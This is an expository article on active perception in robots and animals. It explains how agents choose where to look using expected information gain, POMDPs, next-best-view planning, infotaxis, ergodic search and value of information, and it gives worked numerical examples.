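# Active perception and information-gain exploration in embodied agents: sensing as a means, curiosity as a reward, and goals an agent keeps up for itself

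## What active perception is, and how information gain is measured

Active perception means choosing movements or sensor settings to change what one will sense next. Suppose a robot arm with a camera on its wrist has to find a mug on a cluttered table, and a cardboard box blocks the camera's view of the mug. Moving the camera around the side of the box will help, but better recognition software will not, because no part of the mug is in the picture. Animals also sense actively. Rats sweep their whiskers over objects, bats call and listen for the echo, and people tilt a page towards the light. Researchers in robotics and biology ask how an agent can work out which movement will be the most informative, and what purpose the sensing serves.

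The idea of active perception predates the term. The psychologist James Gibson held that an animal's path through its surroundings determines what it can perceive there. Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972, could plan how to use its cameras and bumpers for a task. The usual definition comes from the roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy. Most machine vision at the time analysed at length whatever pictures it was given, and Bajcsy (1988) objected in *Active Perception* that "we do not just see, we look." Her definition from that year, quoted in *Revisiting active perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2017), describes active sensing as a problem of "intelligent control strategies applied to the data acquisition process". These strategies depend on how the system currently interprets its data, including what it has recognised so far. *Revisiting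 active perception* adds the condition that an active perceiver "knows why it wishes to sense" before it chooses what to sense and how, when and where to do it. This excludes an agent that merely runs a fixed control loop.

"Active" here describes the sensing strategy, not the hardware. Engineers often call radar and sonar active sensors because they send out a signal and measure what comes back. In *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics*, Bajcsy (1989) also counts an ordinary camera as active if the robot moves or refocuses it on purpose, and she treats "active sensing" and "active perception" as one subject. She also argues that vision alone cannot in general determine whether two touching objects can be separated, so the robot has to push them to find out. By the same reasoning, pushing the cardboard box aside is as much active perception as looking around it.

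### Beliefs, and how a look changes them

To choose sensibly where to look, a robot needs some record of what it does not know. This record is usually a belief state, a probability distribution over the things the robot cannot observe directly. "Belief" is a technical term here and implies nothing about whether the robot has a mind.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.5 to the mug being behind the box and 0.5 to its being in a cupboard. It swings the camera round. From the new angle its recognition software reports a mug 90% of the time when a mug is there, and 30% of the time when there is none (a vase sometimes fools it). Bayes' rule gives the new belief. The robot multiplies the old probability of each possibility by the probability of the report under that possibility, then rescales so that the results add up to one:

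$$b'(s) = \frac{P(o \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} P(o \mid s'', a)\, b(s'')}$$

Here $b$ is the old belief, $b'$ the new one, $s$ a possible state of the world, $a$ the action (the camera movement) and $o$ the observation that follows. If the software reports a mug, the probability that the mug is behind the box rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If it reports nothing, the probability drops to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125.

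### Measuring a look in bits

Either report leaves the robot less uncertain than before, and entropy puts a number on the difference. The entropy of a belief is

$$H(b) = -\sum_s b(s) \log_2 b(s)$$

Entropy is zero when one possibility has probability one and largest when all possibilities are equally likely. It is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

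The information gain of an observation is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. A robot that has yet to move its camera cannot use that quantity, since it does not know what it will see. It can, however, list the possible observations, work out the gain from each, and average them, weighting each by how probable it is under the current belief. The result is the expected information gain. For a look that leaves the world as it was,

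$$\mathrm{EIG}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid b, a)\,\big[\,H(b) - H(b')\,\big]$$

where $b'$ is the belief that would follow from action $a$ and observation $o$. Statisticians had this idea before roboticists did. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, single out a paper by Dennis Lindley from 1956 as the forerunner of today's information-based criteria for choosing experiments, and they count planning the path of an aircraft that carries instruments as the design of an experiment. The criterion has hardly changed since: *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (2026) still takes maximising expected information gain as the goal.

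A small example shows how the averaging works. An object is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, so the entropy is $\log_2 4$ = 2 bits. The robot can take a perfect look into one room. With probability 1/4 it finds the object, and all 2 bits of uncertainty disappear. With probability 3/4 the room is empty, which leaves three equally likely rooms and an entropy of $\log_2 3$ ≈ 1.585 bits, a gain of only 0.415. The expected gain is

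$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 0.415 \approx 0.811 \text{ bits}$$

Suppose the robot can instead stand in a corridor, where a sensor reveals which pair of rooms holds the object but not which room of the pair. Two equally likely rooms always remain, so the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1 and the expected gain is exactly 1 bit. This is more than the expected gain from looking into a room, even though a look into a room sometimes finds the object and a corridor look alone never does. The advantage over a whole search is modest. Two looks that each halve the possibilities always locate the object, while going room by room takes 2.25 looks on average.

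The same figures can be calculated another way. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, note that expected information gain equals the mutual information between the unknown quantity and the observation, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information is symmetric, so the gain is also the uncertainty about the observation minus the uncertainty that would remain if one knew the true state. With a perfect sensor none would remain, and the gain is the entropy of the answer. A yes-or-no answer that is "yes" a quarter of the time has an entropy of 0.811 bits, and one that is "yes" half the time has 1 bit, the maximum. Noise lowers the gain, so the camera that sometimes mistakes a vase for a mug has an expected gain of about 0.30 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect camera. In *Active Perception*, Le, Saxena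 and Ng apply the measure to a robot much like the one with the mug. The robot moves about and handles things to find an object, and at each step it takes the action with the highest mutual information.

Expected information gain is never negative, but a single look can still increase entropy. Say the object is in the kitchen with probability 0.85 and in each of the other three rooms with probability 0.05, which gives an entropy of 0.85 bits. If the robot looks in the kitchen and doesn't find the object, three equally likely rooms remain and the entropy rises to 1.585 bits. The look was still a good choice beforehand, with an expected gain of 0.61 bits, and the robot is better informed afterward because it has dropped a confident belief that was wrong.

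The figure also depends on the agent's model and the choice of unknown, both of which the formula takes as given. The probabilities of the possible observations come from the agent's own model of its sensors and surroundings, and Rainforth and colleagues warn that the method works only as well as that model matches reality. They also stress that the unknown can be almost any quantity, while other unknowns in the model may be of no interest. For a robot whose belief state covers only which room holds the object, seeing the colour of the wallpaper provides zero bits of information. If wallpaper colour is added to the list of unknowns, a walk round the house becomes informative. That list usually comes from a bounded task, as Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026) observe of language-model agents in *Agents in the Large*.

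### Acting for reward when the state is hidden

A robot can use expected information gain to choose where to look, but that measure alone gives it no reason to stop looking and pick up the mug. That decision requires a model that covers both looking and acting, and the standard one is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and "partially observable" means that the agent never sees the state itself, only observations that depend on it.

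In the version that Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, set out, a POMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations, together with

- a transition model $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- an observation model $P(o' \mid s', a)$, the probability of observing $o'$ on arriving there;
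- a reward $R(s, a)$ for each state and action;
- an initial belief $b_0$, a number of steps, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Because actions can now change the world, the belief update has one more stage than before:

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o' \mid s', a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\eta(o' \mid b, a)}$$

The agent first carries its old belief forward through the transition model (the sum), then weights each state by the probability of the observation in that state, and divides by $\eta$, the overall probability of the observation, so that the new belief sums to one. If the state does not change, this is Bayes' rule as above.

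A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief. The best policy earns the most expected reward over the remaining steps, and one can define its value $V_t$, with $t$ steps left, by working backwards from the last step:

$$V_t(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s R(s,a)\, b(s) + \gamma \sum_{o'} \eta(o' \mid b, a)\, V_{t-1}(b') \Big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the reward the agent expects immediately. The second is the reward it can expect later, averaged over what it might observe. Neither term includes entropy. Reward depends on states and actions, and information matters only because a different belief $b'$ can lead to a better action.

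The textbook illustration is the Tiger problem, which Lauri and colleagues use as a running example. One of two doors hides a treasure with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger with a penalty of 100. The agent may open a door or listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. Opening a door straight away has an expected reward of −45. After one listen, the agent's belief that the safer door hides the treasure is 0.85, and opening it still has an expected reward of −6.5. Two listens that agree raise the belief to about 0.97 and the expected reward of opening the door to about 6.7. Opening a door breaks even at a belief of 100/110, or about 0.91, which a single listen cannot reach. An agent that maximises only reward can therefore have good reason to listen twice. An observation's value of information is how much it raises the expected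 reward of the best later decision. It is measured in units of reward, whereas information gain is measured in bits.

### Who controls the sensing

This mathematics does not determine which behaviour counts as "active". Tummala and Hartmann (2026), in *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition*, find no agreement on this across neuroscience and engineering. They propose asking instead what an agent controls about its sensing, how it does so, and who is in charge.

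They call it mechanistic control when an agent uses energy to shape the signal that reaches its sensor. The robot does this when it moves its camera, and a bat does it when it emits a call and picks up the echo. Strategic control adds a loop in which what the agent senses, or its current expectations and uncertainty, changes how it continues to sense. The robot might correct its camera's path as the edge of the mug comes into view, or keep the camera still and focus its processing on one corner of the picture. Agentic control is the choice of how to sense in the first place. If a human operator picks the viewpoint and the robot only carries out the movement, the operator has agentic control.

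Some experimental evidence supports separating the choice of a movement from its execution. In a study that Tummala and Hartmann cite, people recognized shapes by touch better when they chose the movements and an experimenter moved their hand than when they moved their own hand along a path the experimenter chose. Choice does not always help, though. In another task, people who found their own way through a maze by touch did worse than those who followed a prescribed route.

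Tummala and Hartmann's framework counts more behavior as active sensing than the restatement by Bajcsy and colleagues does. For example, a robot that drags a touch sensor along the same programmed path whatever it feels has mechanistic control but no strategic control. Tummala and Hartmann still call this active sensing. Bajcsy and her colleagues would not, because a fixed loop has no "why" that changes with the agent's expectations.

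Strategic control can serve instrumental goals, which concern an outcome such as a steady grip or arrival at a place, or epistemic goals, which concern better beliefs and less uncertainty. Tummala and Hartmann warn that sensing that reduces uncertainty need not have an epistemic goal, because it can do so while serving an instrumental one. The camera that swings round the box reduces uncertainty by the same amount whether the robot's objective rewards gaining information or finding mugs. Lamperski, Biswas and colleagues (2026) go further in *Active Sensing Subserves Task-Level Control*, arguing from work on electric fish that sensing movements can arise from the control of a task alone, with no informational goal in the objective. Tummala and Hartmann's warning also complicates one of their own examples. They describe a rodent's whisking as sensing with an epistemic goal because the animal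 is finding out where an object is and what shape it has, but the animal presumably then uses that information, so the whisking may serve an instrumental goal too.

### Three questions inside the word "intrinsic"

The word "intrinsic" has two senses that are easy to confuse. In machine learning, an intrinsic reward is one that a program computes from the agent's own learning, predictions or control, rather than from success at an outside task. In the other sense, an intrinsic goal is one that belongs to the agent. A robot that earns a point for every bit of entropy it removes has an intrinsic reward, but it may or may not have a goal of its own. Using one word for both makes them seem closer than they are. It helps to ask three questions separately.

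The robot may look behind the box only because that helps it get the mug, which is instrumental sensing. Or the information may be a final goal, meaning that the objective counts it for its own sake and not as a means to something else in that objective. We can tell which is the case from how the objective is built, without knowing where the objective came from.

Bajcsy's 1989 theory assumes that the task and its goal are explicitly specified. An objective is predefined if a designer settles its content before the agent acts, whether that objective is "collect bits" or "fetch the mug". Agentic control in Tummala and Hartmann's sense is different. A robot may be entirely free to choose its viewpoints while pursuing a goal that somebody else wrote.

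The mug-finding robot's reward function sits in a file, and it stays there whether the robot finds the mug, smashes it or runs its battery flat. One can imagine agents whose goals do depend on what they do. On some accounts, grouped here under the label value maintenance, a goal is the agent's own because the agent's activity sustains the goal, or the conditions that make it matter. An agent may sustain a goal that first came from someone else. A woman may take over her father's orchard because he told her to, and forty years later her own work may be all that sustains the orchard and her concern for it.

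## How agents compute which movement will tell them most

Expected information gain puts a number on a single look. A camera on a robot's arm can reach thousands of positions, though, and each takes time to reach, so the robot needs a way to compare them. Most methods run some version of this loop:

1. Hold a belief about whatever is unknown.
2. List some candidate movements.
3. Predict what the sensors might pick up after each movement, and how probable each reading is.
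4. Score each movement by its expected information gain, less the cost of making it.
5. Make the movement with the best score, take the reading and update the belief.
6. Return to step 2, or stop if no movement is worth its cost.

A simple score for step 4 is

$$\mathrm{score}(a) = \mathrm{EIG}(a) - \lambda\, c(a)$$

where $c(a)$ is the cost of movement $a$, say in seconds, and $\lambda$ is the number of bits that a second is worth. Suppose the mug-finding robot can spend one second on a poor view worth 0.30 bits, or six seconds on a clear view worth 1 bit. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the scores are 0.20 and 0.40, and the robot goes for the clear view. With $\lambda = 0.2$ they are 0.10 and −0.20, and it takes the poor one. Information theory does not fix $\lambda$. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Active Visual Perception*, a survey that they revised in 2026, note that a metre of movement costs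 a ground vehicle, a drone and a wrist-mounted camera quite different amounts. They would rather see benefits and costs reported separately than folded into one score. They would also have the robot stop when another view could no longer help the task enough to justify its cost, and not after a fixed number of views.

### One name for several unknowns

Applications differ most in step 1. Li and colleagues compare work on several robotic tasks and find that "information gain" refers to a different uncertain quantity in each.

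| Task | What is uncertain | What an informative observation does |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | Which of several objects it is | Separates the candidates that fit the current picture |
| Localisation and mapping | The robot's position, the map, and which landmark is which | Ties the robot or the map to something recognisable |
| Reconstructing a shape | Surfaces that the camera has missed or measured badly | Exposes them from a useful angle |
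| Searching | Where the target is | Makes some places more likely and others less |
| Sharing views between robots | Whatever the receiving robot lacks | Fills that gap, even if the sender was never in doubt |

Bits of information from different rows of the table are therefore not equally valuable. Li and colleagues argue that reducing uncertainty has practical value only if it concerns something that could change the next decision. They also distinguish the objective from the method used to pursue it. Geometric rules, probabilistic planners and learned policies can all be used for any row, so you can't tell from an algorithm's name what its designers wanted it to find out.

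### Scanning an object: the next best view

A robot that is scanning an object has a partial three-dimensional model and must pick the camera position that will fill in most of what is missing. Engineers call this next-best-view planning. The planner needs a list of candidate positions, a model of the camera's range and field of view, and a grid of small cubes called voxels, each with a probability $p_x$ of being solid. A voxel that the camera has never seen starts at 0.5 and has an entropy of 1 bit. One that it has measured well is close to 0 or 1 and has almost none. The planner traces rays from each candidate position $v$ and adds up the entropy that the camera could reach:

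$$G(v) = \sum_x P(x \text{ visible from } v)\, H(p_x)$$

This shortcut for expected information gain assumes that one look removes all uncertainty about every visible voxel and that the voxels are independent, so the planner doesn't have to compute a new belief for each possible image. Other planners ignore entropy and calculate how much unseen surface would come into view.

A fair test of such a planner should compare it with a camera that takes evenly spaced views. For example, if the outside of a mug is divided into 12 patches in a ring and each of 12 camera positions sees 4 neighbouring patches, a camera that moves round one patch at a time needs 9 views to see everything. Picking positions at random, without repeats, takes 5.7 views on average. A planner that always takes the view with the most unseen patches, and chooses the shorter move if two views tie, needs 3. But a camera that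 stops every 120 degrees also needs only 3, without tracking what it has seen or scoring possible views. The planner helps only when something disrupts the even spacing, such as a box beside the mug.

Li and colleagues ask for this kind of comparison, with fixed, random, evenly spread and greedy choices of view as baselines. Without these baselines, researchers can't tell whether a better scan resulted from the choice of views. Li and colleagues also find that many reconstruction studies select from predefined camera positions around an isolated object. Such tests can show that a planner identifies a useful view, but not that a real robot arm could reach it.

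A short list of candidate views may leave out the best one, while a long list requires more ray tracing, collision checks and motion planning. If the planner scores all the views before discarding those the arm can't reach, it can favour views that turn out to be unusable. Li and colleagues describe a recent planner for maintenance inside a fusion reactor that chooses a region on a coarse map and then a viewpoint on a fine one.

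The other weak point is the assumption that any visible surface can be measured. Suppose the mug is polished steel and the depth camera gets no reading from its far side. The planner predicted a large gain, but the real gain is zero because the voxels are still at 0.5. If the planner does not record the failure, it keeps choosing the same view. Newer inspection planners guard against this by predicting whether a surface will return a valid measurement before they count it as seen.

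### Exploring a building without getting lost

A robot in an unfamiliar building usually maps it as a grid of small square cells, each marked free, blocked or unknown. A frontier is a border between free and unknown cells. The simplest exploration rule sends the robot to the nearest frontier and repeats until none is left. It needs only the map, the robot's position and a path planner. Information-based exploration also estimates how many unknown cells the sensors would reveal at each frontier and weighs this against the travel needed to get there.

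Suppose a cupboard 2 metres to the left hides 10 cells, and a hall 10 metres to the right hides 200. Dividing cells by metres gives 5 for the cupboard and 20 for the hall, so a robot following the information-based rule goes to the hall first. It then travels 12 metres back to the cupboard, for a total of 22 metres. A robot that goes to the nearest frontier first travels only 14. But if the battery runs out after 12 metres, the nearest-first robot has mapped 10 cells and the other has mapped 200. Which rule does better depends on whether the experimenter measures the time to finish or the coverage at a deadline.

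The figure of 200 cells is a guess, since the robot has not seen past the frontier. If there were a wall half a metre inside the hall, the estimate would be far too high. Li and colleagues also point out that exploring a large unknown region can add a lot to the map but help very little with the task.

So far the robot has known exactly where it is. Real wheels slip, small errors pile up, and a robot that records walls from the wrong position draws a bent map. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) is the joint estimation of the map and the robot's own position. In active SLAM the robot also picks movements that will improve the estimates. Often the best of these leads back to a familiar place, where the robot can recognise a landmark and correct the error it has built up since its last visit. Roboticists call this closing a loop. A score for active SLAM has to reward both kinds of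 gain:

$$\mathrm{score}(a) = \mathrm{gain}_{\text{map}}(a) + \alpha\, \mathrm{gain}_{\text{position}}(a) - \lambda\, c(a)$$

The weight $\alpha$ is hard to choose because the two gains have very different sizes. Exploring a frontier with 200 unknown cells can yield up to 200 bits. Suppose that closing a loop halves the robot's error in each of two directions and in its heading. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, that yields 1 bit each, or 3 bits in total. With $\alpha = 1$, the robot would head for new ground every time while its position error grew. Halving the cell width would raise the 200 bits to 800 but leave the 3 bits unchanged. Li and colleagues describe one policy under which the robot keeps entering unknown areas as its position estimate gets worse, and another under which it stays near familiar landmarks and hardly extends the map.

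In principle, a single belief over both the map and the robot's position would handle the weighting, because a reading gives less information about the walls when the robot is unsure where it took the reading. Computing such a belief for every possible route is too much work for a robot of any complexity, so designers simplify the belief or look only a short way ahead. Comparing the results is also awkward, because well-known datasets such as KITTI consist of recorded journeys, which don't show what the robot would have seen on a different route. Designers can use these datasets to test the mapping, but they need an interactive simulator or a real robot to test the choice of route.

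### Following a smell: infotaxis

A bacterium can find food by moving toward higher concentrations. A moth following a scent on the wind can't rely on this method, because turbulence breaks the scent into scattered patches with long gaps between them. In 2007 Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman, in *‘Infotaxis’ as a strategy for searching without gradients*, proposed that such a searcher could choose its movements to gain information about where the source is. The searcher keeps a probability for each possible source location and updates these probabilities after both detections and silences, using a model of how often it should detect odour at each distance. At each step it considers moving to a neighbouring grid cell or standing still, and chooses the option with the largest expected fall in entropy.

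For a move from $r$ to $r_j$, the expected change in entropy is

$$\overline{\Delta S}(r \to r_j) = P_t(r_j)\,[-S] + [1 - P_t(r_j)]\,[\rho_0\,\Delta S_0 + \rho_1\,\Delta S_1 + \dots]$$

Here $S$ is the current entropy and $P_t(r_j)$ is the probability that the source is at $r_j$. If the source is there, the search ends and the entropy falls to zero, which gives the first term. If not, the searcher makes $k$ detections with probability $\rho_k$, and its entropy changes by $\Delta S_k$, which reflects both the detections and the knowledge that the source is not at $r_j$. The detection probabilities follow a Poisson law, $\rho_k = h^k e^{-h}/k!$, where $h$ is the number of detections expected at $r_j$, averaged over the current belief. If the entropy is 4 nats and the source has a 5% chance of being at $r_j$, the first term contributes an expected reduction of 0.2 nats. The first term draws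 the searcher towards places where the source is likely to be, and the second towards places where the next sniff will be informative.

Vergassola and colleagues simulated searches on a grid of 512 by 512 cells, with odour particles that typically travelled 50 cells before they decayed. At large distances, the average search time grew in proportion to the starting distance from the source, whereas it would grow exponentially for a searcher that stood still and averaged out the noise until it could detect a gradient. Without wind, the simulated searcher spiralled outwards until it began to detect particles. With wind, it zigzagged and cast from side to side much as moths do, although they warned that similar paths do not imply similar decisions.

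Infotaxis, which chooses moves by information gain, does not minimise the time to reach the source, and Loisy and Eloy (2021) measured the difference in *Searching for a source without gradients*. They modelled the search as a POMDP with a penalty of one unit per step, and simulated it in one to four dimensions over a wide range of source strengths and odour ranges. In almost every setting, infotaxis failed in fewer than one search in a thousand. They then trained neural networks to approximate the fastest possible policy. These networks found the source in 20 to 50% less time than infotaxis in one dimension, but only 5 to 15% less in two. Training was too demanding for them to try three dimensions.

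The few settings in which infotaxis often failed are instructive. When the source was strong and its odour did not spread far, the searcher could sometimes work out exactly where it was from a distance. Its entropy was then zero, no move could lower it further, and the searcher had no reason to go there. Entropy takes no account of how far away the source is. Loisy and Eloy's remedy, space-aware infotaxis, puts the distance back by minimising the expected value of

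$$J = \log_2\!\left(D + 2^{H-1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $D$ is the average distance to the source under the current belief, counted in grid steps. The rest of the bracket is the average number of steps needed to check $2^H$ equally likely cells one after another. With 64 such cells ($H$ = 6 bits) and an average distance of 10, the bracket comes to 41.5 steps. Once the source is located, $H$ is zero and only the distance remains, so the searcher walks to it. This rule also looks one step ahead and costs about the same to compute, and it came close to the trained networks wherever Loisy and Eloy compared the two. In three dimensions, where they had no trained networks to compare it with, it beat ordinary infotaxis by only 2 or 3%. It has its own failure, too. With very weak sources in two or three dimensions, the searcher spirals out, returns to the middle and stays there.

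Researchers disagree about why infotaxis works so well. Vergassola and colleagues argued that a search starting with entropy $S$ takes at least about $e^{S-1}$ steps, so a fast search has to reduce entropy. Loisy and Eloy reply that this bound holds only for a searcher that gets no further cues on the way. They argue instead that infotaxis works because the expected remaining search time is a concave function of the belief, which makes it lowest at the extremes, where one place has all the probability. Entropy is also lowest there, so reducing it tends to shorten the search, though it is not the same as minimizing search time.

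*Olfactory search* (2024), a review, describes infotaxis as biased towards exploration and presents the space-aware version as one way to correct this. Another variant, entrotaxis, scores a move by how unpredictable the next reading is. It beat infotaxis in an earlier study where the source's strength was unknown, but Loisy and Eloy found no advantage in their tests.

### Looking several steps ahead

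Infotaxis is greedy, meaning that it chooses the best next step without considering later ones. A greedy agent can get stuck even when its model is perfect. Suppose the mug-finding robot can gain 0.05 bits by tilting its camera, or 1 bit by driving round the table in two moves, where the first move shows nothing new and the second reveals the whole hiding place. If the robot scores one move at a time, it compares 0.05 bits with 0 and tilts its camera. A second tilt may gain only 0.01 bits, but that is still more than 0, so the robot tilts again. If it scored pairs of moves, it would compare 1 bit for driving with 0.06 for two tilts, and start driving.

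In *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, Little and Sommer (2011) simulated agents that had to learn what their own actions did. One of their worlds was a maze of 36 rooms, where an agent could learn about a distant room only by first walking to it, and 30 hidden transporters sent it back to a base. They found that when an agent's position limits it this strongly, it has to coordinate its actions over time to learn efficiently.

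The amount of computation grows quickly as an agent plans further ahead. *Active Learning in Robotics* (2021) notes that even one step of infotaxis requires computing a new belief for every possible measurement after every possible action. Five actions and three possible readings give 15 beliefs, each covering 262,144 cells on the grid that Vergassola and colleagues used. Looking five steps ahead requires $15^5$ (about 760,000) beliefs for a single decision.

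Planning further ahead can bring little benefit. Loisy and Eloy tested infotaxis with longer horizons and found that mean search time fell by 40% in the smallest one-dimensional problem, but by only 15% and 7% in larger ones. The reductions were 3% and 11% in two dimensions and 3% in three. In one two-dimensional case, looking five steps ahead was worse than looking one step ahead. In one dimension, their one-step rule that included distance did better than infotaxis with any of the longer horizons. Infotaxis is short-sighted, but it also optimises a proxy for search time rather than search time itself, and planning further ahead optimises that proxy more thoroughly.

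A common compromise is to plan a few moves, carry out the first, take a reading and plan again. Li and colleagues report recent systems that do this for tracking and exploration, some of which sample promising sequences of moves instead of checking them all. They also caution that a planner can only choose from its list of candidate views, however far ahead it plans.

### Spending time in proportion to information

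Both greedy and far-sighted planners can spend all their time at the place with the highest expected information. Ergodic search instead divides the time among places in proportion to their expected information. If one side of a room has 70% of the expected information and the other side has 30%, the agent should spend about seven seconds of a ten-second search on the first side and three on the second.

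The planner starts from a map of expected information over the whole area. For a path $x(t)$ of duration $T$, Miller, Silverman and colleagues (2017), in *Ergodic Exploration of Distributed Information*, define the share of time spent at each point $x$ as

$$C(x) = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \delta\,[x - x(t)]\,dt$$

where $\delta$ is a spike that counts the moments when the path is at $x$. The planner looks for a path whose $C$ matches the information map. A path is a thin line and the map is a smooth surface, so the two never match exactly. The usual measure of the mismatch breaks both into wave-like patterns and compares the amounts:

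$$\mathcal{E} = \sum_k \Lambda_k\,|c_k - \phi_k|^2$$

Here $c_k$ is the amount of pattern $k$ in the path, $\phi_k$ is the amount in the map, and the weights $\Lambda_k$ are larger for coarse patterns than for fine ones. The path therefore matches the broad regions of the map first and the details later, if there is time.

Chen, Murphey and MacIver (2020), in *Tuning movement for sensing in an uncertain world*, also accounted for the energy used in moving and compared the resulting paths with those of animals. They mainly studied a weakly electric fish, which senses its surroundings with its own electric field and likes to stay inside a shelter. They slid the shelter back and forth in the dark and, in some trials, jammed the fish's electric sense. Over 21 trials, the fish made significantly more extra movement when the signal was weak, and Chen and colleagues estimate that it used about four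 times as much energy. Simulated ergodic search showed the same increase, while simulated infotaxis followed the shelter with almost no extra movement.

They also tested whether the extra movements help the simulated fish track the shelter. They took the paths that ergodic search had produced with a weak signal and gradually filtered out the fast back-and-forth component, running eight trials at each level of filtering. Filtering raised the tracking error from about 50% to about 75% of the distance between the middle of the shelter's path and either end. It also cut the energy used from roughly 30 times what it would take to follow the shelter exactly to less than 5 times.

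The ergodic account also fitted data from moles, cockroaches and hawkmoths, but these fits are not fully independent tests, because Chen and colleagues chose the simulation's main settings to suit the fish, kept them for the mole and the cockroach, and changed several for the moth. The simulated animals all moved along a line. Lamperski and colleagues explain such sensing movements by feedback control, as the previous section described, but they consider the two explanations compatible.

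One result seems to contradict the work on smell. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, moles and cockroaches using infotaxis stopped moving when the signal was weak, whereas the infotactic searchers of Vergassola and colleagues spiralled outwards when they detected nothing. This is probably because Vergassola's searcher rules out each cell by entering it, so it can always gain some information by moving to a new one. Chen's trackers could not rule out places this way, so they had no reason to move when every direction looked equally uninformative.

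Ergodic search has its clearest advantage when there are distractors, objects that resemble the target. In simulation, Chen and colleagues found that infotaxis went to one peak of expected information and stayed there, while ergodic search also sampled the rest of the area and found the target. Miller and colleagues report a similar advantage for a robot searching a water tank with an artificial electric sense. When there was no distractor, their ergodic method did about as well as the alternatives. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that maximising information works well with a single target, a strong signal and a belief with one peak.

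Most of the recent work extends the method to harder settings. Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, review versions for teams of robots, curved surfaces and paths with safety guarantees. Their co-author Murphey worked on both the tank robot and the fish, so the review is an insider's account. They also promote ergodic paths for collecting training data, because most learning algorithms assume independent samples, and consecutive readings along an ordinary path tend to be similar.

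Their toy example shows how many more measurements even coverage can take. A rectangle is hidden in a square, and a sensor reports only whether a given point lies inside it. Measuring an evenly spaced grid of $n$ by $n$ points finds each side to within one grid spacing, which takes 4,096 measurements for $n = 64$. A robot that already has one point inside the rectangle can find each side to the same precision by repeated halving, with 6 measurements a side and 24 in all. But halving depends on the hidden shape being a rectangle. If it is a ring or two separate blobs, the 24 measurements still produce a rectangle, and the grid would have revealed the error.

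### When the sensor model is wrong

All these scores come from the agent's own model of its sensors. Suppose a robot's recognition software reports a mug 90% of the time when one is there and 30% of the time when there is none. If the robot treats repeated looks as independent, each report of a mug triples the odds that one is there. Starting from even odds, three reports in a row raise the probability to 0.75, then 0.90, then 0.96. But if the robot has not moved, a vase that the software mistook for a mug once will be mistaken for one every time. The second and third reports then add no information, so the probability should stay at 0.75.

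Vergassola and colleagues measured how much a similar mistake slows a search. They ran their simulated searcher through recorded images of dye in a turbulent jet, where detections come in clusters because one patch of dye can trigger several. The searcher's model treated the detections as independent. The searcher circled the places where it had found dye and still reached the source, but took twice as long as in a simulation where detections were independent.

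Designers can build some sensor failures into the model in advance. *Multi-Agent Ergodic Exploration under Smoke-Based, Time-Varying Sensor Visibility Constraints* (2025) plans paths for a team of robots and gives each place a coefficient for how well the sensors work there, which falls to zero where smoke blocks them completely. The planner still assumes that the uncertainty about the targets is known throughout. Sun and colleagues list the source of the information map among the open problems of ergodic control.

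An agent can't detect a fault from its own figures if its model leaves that fault out. In the vase example, the robot's entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.22 over the three reports, roughly as it would in a successful search. Li and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare the predicted value of an observation with the actual improvement. For this robot, that means checking its reports against where the mug really is.

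## The case that sensing serves the task

Checking a robot's reports against the mug's true location judges its sensing by the task, regardless of how many bits it seemed to gain. One view of active perception holds that the task is the only standard an agent needs. On this view, an agent that acts to maximize task reward already looks as often and as carefully as it should. A separate reward for information would at best do nothing, and at worst it would encourage the agent to keep looking when it should be acting. The argument began in decision theory, and control theorists have since added a version in which an animal with ordinary senses can't do its task at all without extra movements.

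### What a look is worth

The engineer Ronald Howard argued in 1966 that probabilities alone cannot show how much a piece of information matters, because that also depends on what is at stake. The value of information of a look is the expected reward of the best decision after it, minus the expected reward of the best decision without it:

$$\mathrm{VOI} = \sum_o P(o)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a) \mid o] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a)]$$

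Here $o$ is a possible observation, $a$ is an action, and $R(a)$ is the reward it brings.

Suppose a robot needs a battery that is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. It may open only one door, and finding the battery is worth 1. If it guesses, its expected reward is 0.5. If it can first take a look that identifies the right door 80% of the time, it can open the door the look indicates and expect 0.8. The look is therefore worth 0.30. It also lowers the entropy of the robot's belief from 1 bit to 0.722 bits, an information gain of 0.278 bits, which is close to 0.30 only by coincidence.

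The wall beside the doors could be any of eight equally likely colours. Reading the colour gains 3 bits, nearly eleven times as much as the look, but doesn't help the agent find the battery, because the battery is just as likely to be behind either door whatever the colour.

A look can also give information about the doors and still have no value. If the odds are already 95 to 5, the same 80% look gains 0.056 bits. A reading that favours the unlikely door lowers the probability of the likely one from 0.95 to 0.83, so the robot still opens the likely one. The look is worth nothing because no reading can change the robot's choice.

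| What the robot observes | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 80% look, doors at 50 to 50 | 0.278 | 0.30 |
| 80% look, doors at 70 to 30 | 0.236 | 0.10 |
| 80% look, doors at 95 to 5 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Colour of the wall | 3 | 0 |

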